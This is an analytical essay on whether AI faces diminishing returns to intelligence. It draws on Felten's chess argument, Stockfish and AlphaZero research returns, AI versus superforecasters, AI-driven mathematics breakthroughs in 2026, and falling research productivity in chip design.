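In a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the quality of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if machine design followed the same pattern, with exponential improvement in the designer bringing only linear improvement in its designs.

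Let I be the intelligence of a machine that improves itself, and suppose that its rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence:

dI/dt = k log I.

Dividing by log I and adding up the changes until time T gives

∫ dI / log I = kT.

A logarithm changes so slowly that, once I is large, the left side is close to I / log I. Intelligence is therefore about kT log I. Since I grows only slightly faster than T, log I is close to log T, and so

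I ≈ kT log T.

Felten gave this result and described it as barely more than linear. Between T = 100 and T = 10,000, time increases a hundredfold and intelligence about two hundredfold. Growth of 1% per unit of time would multiply intelligence by roughly 10^43 over the same period. Felten's machine therefore never explodes, much like Benthall's system with linear recalcitrance.

Some readers objected to Felten's choice of scale. In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes the same predictions, and that chess programs had improved exponentially on that scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. Those are good reasons to use Elo for chess players, but we can infer little from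 them about how much a better AI would add to AI research.

But changing the rating scale doesn't produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose we exponentiate the ratings so that the ratio of two players' ratings equals the ratio of their expected scores. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, the new rating grows as roughly the 0.6th power of computing. If a machine improved itself at a rate proportional to I^0.6, its intelligence would grow as about T^2.5. This is much faster than T log T, but each doubling would still take longer than the last.

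The larger weakness is the comparison between playing chess and designing AI. Chess has logarithmic returns largely because the possible lines multiply with every move. Some AI research may be similar, such as trying out combinations of settings, but researchers can also invent a better way to search, which a program can't do in the middle of a game. Felten acknowledged that nobody knows whether design also has logarithmic returns. He thought it very plausible based on complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, and he put the burden of proof on believers in an explosion. This is a fair reply to Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it isn't evidence that returns to design are logarithmic. The people who write chess programs are a better place to look for that evidence, since their work is design.

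### The return to research on chess software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the return to research for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for more than a decade. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes. They measured output by how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one, counting every 99-point gain in Elo rating as a doubling of efficiency.

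With 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024, they fitted the equation

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ,

where A is efficiency, I is now research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra effort speeds up progress more. The return to research, r, is λ/β. They also allowed for random variation with occasional large jumps, because efficiency leapt in 2020. The best fit had β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

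If Stockfish could do its own programming, so that research effort grew in step with efficiency, the fitted equation would make each doubling of efficiency take about 6% longer than the last. (The simpler formula for r in the opening section would give 16%, because it assumes λ is 1.) But the estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data can't rule out steady or even accelerating progress. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing is a valid way to estimate r only when effort and efficiency have both settled into steady exponential growth. Here it would have given a badly misleading 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%.

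The estimate of r also depends on how Elo is converted to efficiency. Counting 99 points as a doubling matches a rule on the Stockfish wiki page *Useful data*, 1.43 points for each 1% increase in speed, but the page recommends the rule only for increases of up to about 5%. A test on the same page with eight times the thinking time gave 73 points per doubling, which matches the figure Thompson and colleagues found across six decades of programs. In the fitted equation, r is inversely proportional to the number of points per doubling. At 73 points, the same data would give an r of about 1.12, so a reasonable change in the conversion can move chess from a fizzle to an explosion.

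Erdil and colleagues also warn that volunteers may lend more computers when progress looks promising, which would make effort partly a result of progress. Counting tests leaves out the programmers' skill and any ideas they borrow from other projects.

Even a perfect estimate for Stockfish could be misleading about AI in general, because chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, and a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. The same paper's rougher estimates for four other kinds of software were all above 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the efficiency return for AI research at 1.07.

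### AlphaZero

In December 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. For each position, a neural network gives every possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search uses these numbers to decide which sequences of moves to explore, and then chooses a move. After many games, the program adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its predictions to the actual results. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

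AlphaZero is the nearest thing in chess to Good's self-improving machine, although it improves only its play and can't change its own design. It started with the rules of the game and random moves, and overtook Stockfish after 300,000 training steps, which took four hours with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. After 700,000 steps it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72. That score of 64% converts to a lead of 100 rating points, so the final 400,000 steps had added only about that much. The comparison is rough because the programs had one second per move in the earlier games and a minute in the match. A reader of Felten's follow-up complained that the match was unfair, since Stockfish played without its usual tables of openings and endgames and couldn't save time for difficult moves.

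One result does suggest a higher return. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. This finding covers only computing used during play, so it doesn't show whether later research on chess programs became more productive. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so there are no later versions to compare. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), AlphaZero's success led open-source programmers to build neural networks into engines that anyone could use. One of these was Leela Chess Zero, which later became important to Stockfish.

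### Stockfish's neural network

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using handcrafted rules for factors such as material and king safety. That August, its programmers added NNUE, a small neural network adapted from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). They kept the old search but used the network to evaluate the positions that the search reached. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 rating points over 60,000 test games, and 89 points over another 40,000 games with more computation.

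Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish under the same conditions, with three lengths of game. Its figures give the following gains before, during and after the switch:

| Period | Versions | 8-second games | 1-minute games | 2.4-minute games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 8 to 11 | 39 points a year | 32 a year | 41 a year |
| Jan – Sept 2020 | 11 to 12 | 168 points in total | 105 in total | 90 in total |
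| Sept 2020 – Apr 2022 | 12 to 15 | 83 points a year | 72 a year | 42 a year |
| Apr 2022 – Jan 2026 | 15 to 18 | 24 points a year | 6 a year | 17 a year |

At the old pace, Stockfish would have gained about 20 to 25 points between versions 11 and 12. It gained more than that, and the extra was equal to between one and a half and four years of progress at the old pace, depending on the length of the games. For about 20 months afterwards, it improved about twice as fast as before in the two shorter kinds of game. Progress then fell below the old pace in all three kinds.

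The faster period looks like a temporarily higher return, because the network gave programmers something new to improve. It was about 90 points stronger than the handcrafted rules when it arrived. By the time the team deleted those rules in August 2023, the gap had grown to about 250 points, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. AlphaZero's approach contributed too. Stockfish's programmers worked with the Leela team on version 14, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. Some of the faster progress could also have come from more testing, which the ratings don't take into account.

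The later slowdown is less certain, because draws shrink the rating gaps between engines. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The versions are a little over three years apart, so efficiency grew by about 76% a year in the ten-second games and 139% a year in the one-minute games. Both rates are above the 55% a year that Erdil and colleagues found for 2013 to 2024.

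But efficiency can also be misleading near a ceiling. From fairly balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 Elo points in the ten-second games and by 72 in the one-minute games. Stockfish 14 needed so much extra time in the longer games because extra time had almost stopped helping it. Going from six times its opponent's time to eight times closed the gap by only four points. Recent progress is probably greater than Elo suggests and smaller than efficiency suggests. There is good evidence that the neural network brought a large one-off gain, reasonable evidence that it raised the return for a year or two, and no good evidence that it raised the return permanently.

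### Perfect play

No chess player can do better than make the best move every time. In his follow-up, Felten showed how this limits ratings. Suppose Alice makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She plays at least half of her games without a mistake, and she would draw those against a perfect opponent. Even if she lost all the others, she would score 25%, which puts her no more than about 200 Elo points below that opponent.

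Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan had suggested a rating ceiling of around 3600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and expected progress to level off within a few years. This was a fairly good forecast for slower games, since Stockfish gained only 22 points in the one-minute games between April 2022 and January 2026. The 3600 figure is less reliable. Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 at 3665 in its longest games, but ratings from different lists aren't comparable, because the programs play different opponents. There is also still some room for improvement, since the Stockfish project found that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

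Any ceiling on chess skill is far above the best humans. Thompson and colleagues put the top program of July 2021 at 3547, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, peaked at 2882. That 665-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of about 2%, although according to the Stockfish FAQ the difference is now too large to measure properly. At 73 points per doubling of computing power, a program at Carlsen's level would need more than 500 times as much to close the gap through hardware alone.

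Programs became that strong despite diminishing returns because computing power and software improved exponentially, even as each further gain required more resources. Felten's nearly straight line continues past the human level without flattening. Chess has an optimum, as Chollet says, but the best humans were still well short of it after centuries of study. Chess also has no luck and no hidden information, so a player can keep gaining by making fewer mistakes.

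## Mathematics and political forecasting compared

Unlike chess, elections involve plenty of luck and hidden information. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, use elections as an example of where extra intelligence stops helping. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess. In many others, they say, trained people already make few avoidable errors, and most of the remaining error can't be reduced because the outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody has. They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple software to help them.

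Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on luck, and a mathematician can find one without new measurements. Largely the same AI models worked on mathematics and political forecasting in 2026, so any large difference in their results is probably due to the fields rather than the models.

### Irreducible error

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

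Let p be the probability of an event given everything that anyone could know about it in advance, and let q be the probability that a forecaster gives. The forecaster's average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the forecaster's expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Skill can reduce only the second term. If p is 70%, the first term is 0.21, so no forecaster can average less than that. A forecaster who is 20 percentage points off averages 0.25, one who is 10 points off averages 0.22, and one who is 5 points off averages 0.2125. Each halving of the mistake lowers the average error only a quarter as much as the previous halving did.

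New information can lower this limit, so calling it "irreducible" is slightly misleading. If a candidate leads by one point in polls with a typical error of four points (one standard deviation), her chance of winning is about 60%, and even a perfect forecaster would average a score of 0.24. If better polls had a typical error of two points and showed the same lead, her chance would be 69% and the perfect forecaster would average 0.21. A forecaster whose estimate from the old polls was off by ten percentage points would gain only about a third as much by correcting it. In this example it makes more sense to pay for better polls than for a better forecaster.

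We can't tell from this how close people are to the limit, because each election happens only once and so nobody learns its p. The usual substitute is to test whether any person or machine can beat the best human forecasters.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in large forecasting tournaments. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared them with AI on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

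By July 2026 the gap had roughly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A statistical test found no evidence that it was less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions depend more on judgement than the benchmark's other questions, which cover things like economic statistics and share prices.

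Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. This is a serious objection, since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round for the autumn.

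Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions each season. Because the questions are still unresolved, a model can't have already read the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites that risk as the reason to distrust papers that claim models beat superforecasters on past questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the following scores for a team of the best bots, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

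| Season | Bots' score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December, was nearly a tie, with a p-value of 0.935. Individually, the professionals still had an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as support for its view, but the results of the 2026 seasons no longer provide that support.

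AI's results look even better in open tournaments. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and that AI held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also warned that these are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

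### Have forecasters reached the limit?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and on Metaculus it has only matched a team of them. But AI went from clearly behind to level in about a year, and it would be an odd coincidence if it stopped there. Either the best people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or AI will pass them soon.

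One reason to suspect a limit is that nobody seems able to beat the crowd. On many ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which combines the opinions of everyone trading there. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters as of 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they saw. None beat it convincingly after allowing for the number of tests, a correction needed because a few among hundreds of forecasters will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

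This is what we would expect to see if the forecasts were near the irreducible error, but also if the AI were copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier result in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US central bank, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices to do so. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI went below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse on the Brier score, so it takes many such cases to establish an advantage.

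If AI could reliably make money on prediction markets, that would show that it is possible to forecast better than the crowd. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander believes him. But founders whose bots lost everything are less likely to discuss it at conferences, and a trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than other people, even if their forecasts are just as good once they have read it.

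The best evidence that people are not at the limit comes from forecasts about AI. According to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one in November. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But chance would push some forecasts too high and others too low, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest a consistent bias, which is by definition reducible.

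People may also be further from the limit on conditional questions, which tournaments rarely include. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. Those frequencies would be close to p, at least for the game, and would show directly how much the best forecaster could still improve.

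### Ten times the accuracy for five more days

Irreducible error sets a hard limit on how accurate a forecast can be with a given amount of information. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even collecting much more information helps little. Noahpinion's version of the argument for diminishing returns is that perfect knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the future, but even the smallest measurement error eventually ruins the forecast.

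Take a system in which errors double every 1.5 days. If the first measurement is off by e, the forecast is off by e × 2^(t/1.5) after t days. It remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

t = 1.5 × log₂(E/e) days.

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by 1.5 × log₂(10), or about 5 days, so forecasting a month further ahead would require measurements a million times as accurate. Chess follows the same curve, with each fixed gain in rating requiring another doubling of computing. But a chess program improves by searching for longer, whereas a weather forecaster needs better instruments, which cleverer analysis of the same readings can't replace.

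It is less clear how well chaos describes politics. Some outcomes depend on tiny causes, such as an assassin's aim, while others are stable for years because most people vote for the same party each time. Nobody has measured how long errors in election forecasts take to double. Chaos is therefore a reason to expect steeply diminishing returns to intelligence in forecasting distant political events, but we can infer little from it about an election next month.

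### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, generalised this kind of reasoning in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics, in which a farmer with plenty of workers but little land gains almost nothing by hiring another. He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and looking for whatever else is in short supply when intelligence is abundant.

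Amodei named five such factors. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few experimental results to choose between them. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some problems are inherently complex. His example is the chaotic motion of three bodies under gravity, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now. Human constraints include laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

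Some of these limits are firmer than others. Amodei expected the other factors to limit intelligence at first, but expected AI to gradually find ways around them, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer animals or less time. He still thought that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In a footnote to the essay about the intelligence explosion, he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of diminishing returns to intelligence.

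Political forecasting faces several of these factors at once. Facts are missing, some of the causes are chaotic, and forecasters can test a prediction only by waiting for the result. Pure mathematics mostly avoids these factors because it needs no laboratory or permission, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof. If Amodei's account is right, more intelligence should make the largest difference in mathematics.

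### What AI proved in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. The function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

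Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three results within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. The 372 included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to an AI-generated ranking.

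Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 on each problem where it made progress, which could easily be less than a mathematician earns in a month.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, includes a breakthrough that departs far from the earlier trend. It concerns the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, called matrices. For tables with n rows, the number of steps grows roughly as a power of n. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, and no method can have an exponent below 2, because reading the tables already takes n² steps. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371, a typical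 case of diminishing returns. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a gain more than twenty times as large as that of the previous 34 years. This result does not yet show how hard further progress toward 2 will be.

djbinder measured the wider wave by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes reach by searching through huge numbers of cases. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%.

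OpenAI reported no progress on about 3,600 of the mathematical problems it tried. A November 2026 report by Yam News lists several of the Millennium Prize problems as unsolved, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Hodge conjecture and part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the physics of elementary particles, are also open.

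The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about equations called elliptic curves, is also open, but AI has made progress on it. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, describes two results that prove the conjecture's full formula for almost all the curves in certain families, though that still leaves out infinitely many curves.

### The threshold effect

It is tempting to conclude from these numbers that AI became vastly more intelligent in the middle of 2026. A much smaller improvement could have produced the same wave. Consider a proof that needs 100 correct steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance changes quickly as the model becomes more reliable:

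| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the proof |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Between the first row and the third, the model goes from almost never solving the problem to often solving it. Progress below that range is hard to see because the model keeps failing, and little is left to gain on that problem above it. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the exact numbers are only an illustration, but any task that needs many things to go right at once has a similar threshold.

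If the thresholds for different problems were spread evenly, the total number of solved problems would still rise smoothly. But the thresholds for famous open problems are probably uneven, because mathematicians solve the problems within their reach and leave the rest. Many may therefore lie just beyond what people can do. If so, a model that became slightly better than the best people would solve many of them in a short time.

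A burst of results can therefore occur while ability improves steadily, or even while its gains shrink. Researchers may face diminishing returns to computing, needing more of it for each small improvement in a model, while each improvement solves more problems than the one before, at least until the model has worked through the available problems.

### Were the first problems the easiest?

Every model solves the problems it finds easy first, so the ones that remain are harder on average. OpenAI's October model solved 9% of its problems the first time. If it tried the other 3,600 again, it would probably solve a much smaller share. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, as hoping that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". His site moved 111 problems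 from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although for some of them people had rediscovered an old solution.

Success rates from different months are a poor guide to whether easy problems are running out. In August 2026, a writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried, and noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI's rate in October was about 9%, but Leech and colleagues mention an earlier announcement with a rate of 45%. Each figure comes from a different set of problems, and a company can raise its rate by choosing easier ones.

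The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, is better evidence that AI had not used up everything within its reach in October. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, are on the line at 1/2. For more than a century, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the right-hand edge of the strip. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8. About six weeks later, in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis.

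That was a different company's model, guided by a mathematician, so it shows that the limit moved but not that it will keep moving at the same speed. Solving easier problems can also make harder ones easier, because a new theorem can be a tool for proving others. Some of the 3,600 remaining problems may already be easier than they were in October. Mathematics won't run out of problems, and it has no equivalent of perfect play in checkers or chess, beyond which a better player gains nothing. Returns could still fall steeply as the problems get harder.

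### Why daily life changed so little

In his Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith points out that AI disrupted the work of mathematicians before that of truck drivers, and that there are slightly more long-haul drivers than a decade ago. People use AI every day, he writes, but they still commute to work, look at their phones and collect a paycheck. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has already arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental". Sosin invites anyone who doubts this to talk to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and decide which is smarter.

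Sosin argues that reasoning fills in the gaps between known facts. In mathematics and programming, the gaps are predictable and people can check the results, so a better reasoner can fill them almost without limit. Most of what matters to people depends on complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to collect new facts. This is close to Amodei's view, but Sosin puts more weight on missing data and less on laws and habits.

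The mathematical results themselves had little immediate effect because most of them have no use yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but it saves so few steps that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. Pure mathematics has often taken decades to find an application, so we can infer almost nothing about the eventual value of these results from a few months without one.

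Smith gives three reasons why AI could transform the economy even if individual intelligence levels off. The first is that companies can run many copies of a model, though how much this helps depends on the field. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. One valid proof is enough, and a computer can identify it.

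In forecasting, nobody can tell which copy is right until the event happens, so the usual method is to average them. Averaging removes only the mistakes that the copies don't share. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n).

If copies of a forecaster make errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging even a million of them removes only a fifth of the variance. Adding worse forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. On Metaculus, the team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals in the summer, while a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points a question.

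Smith's second reason is that AI could quickly learn knowledge that people can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chip-making machines using many small tricks, and no employee knows them all. Smith suggests that AI could watch every worker and sensor in a factory and quickly propose improvements that would take people decades to accumulate. This is plausible, but the factory would still have to test each proposal on a real production line, and the tests can go only as fast as the line runs. The gain would be greatest in factories where tests are quick and cheap.

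The third reason is memory. Smith imagines "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that a computer could learn and use. His example is language, which AI can produce fluently even though linguists never found simple rules that fully describe it. He wonders whether economics and politics follow similar laws. If they do, much of what looks like irreducible error in political forecasting is a pattern that people can't see, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the limit.

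Forecasting contests have so far offered little support for this idea. An AI that had discovered hidden laws of politics should beat the professionals on Metaculus by a wide margin, but current systems only draw with them. The contests are a weak test, though, because most of these systems use general language models, which learned mainly from what people have written, and search for the same news that human forecasters read. A system trained directly on vast records of behaviour might find patterns that these systems miss.

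For now, differences in the AI don't easily explain the contrast between the two fields. In the second half of 2026, leading models resolved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while forecasting systems built on such models struggled to beat market prices. As far as anyone can tell, Chollet's comparison to a nearly round ball fits short-term political forecasting but not mathematics. AI research resembles both fields. A programmer can find out in seconds whether new code runs, but learning whether a new training method works on the largest models requires paying for a training run and waiting for the result.

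## Computer chips: breakthroughs bought with ever more researchers

Chip designers also have to wait for a factory to make a new circuit before they know exactly how it will behave, because simulations can't fully show this. Even so, chips improved at a steady pace for half a century. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Transistors are the tiny switches that do the computing. According to Thorstad, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years.

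### The cost of each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They defined research productivity as

growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output by the density of transistors, which it assumes grows at a constant 35% a year (compounded continuously, this doubles the density every two years). To count researchers, it adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average pay of highly educated workers. If a company spends $10 million on research in a year when such workers earn $50,000, it counts as having 200 researchers. Less talented researchers add less to the count because companies pay them less.

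On this measure, the industry had 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, but chip density grew no faster, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much growth. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, which means it halved about every ten years.

The measured fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Intel works on many things besides denser chips, and the semiconductor share of its patents dropped from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, productivity fell 8-fold instead of 18-fold. For Intel alone it fell 347-fold, but that figure is a poor guide to the whole industry, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

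Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling of chip density as the same amount of output. Density rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so if we count transistors instead, each researcher added more than 160,000 times as many in 2014 as in 1971. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Doublings are the better unit for judging an intelligence explosion, because chips that are twice as powerful can run about twice as many AI researchers.

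### Chips compared with corn

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Research productivity also fell in most of the companies they examined. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews their paper, a follow-up found similar results outside the United States.

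There were some exceptions. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but its productivity then fell steeply. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. Productivity in drug development fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then rose to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

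Productivity per researcher is a poor guide to how quickly a field is running out of ideas, because it also falls when the field hires more people and they get through the easy ideas sooner. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used the equation

(1/A) dA/dt = α A^(−β) S,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. A larger β means that each step forward makes the next one harder by a larger amount. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the doubling before it, which gives the last column below.

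| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Research for each doubling, relative to the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Cotton seed | −3.4% | 2.5 | 6 times |
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean seed | −7.3% | 6.3 | 80 times |
| Wheat seed | −6.1% | 6.8 | 110 times |
| Corn seed | −9.9% | 7.2 | 150 times |

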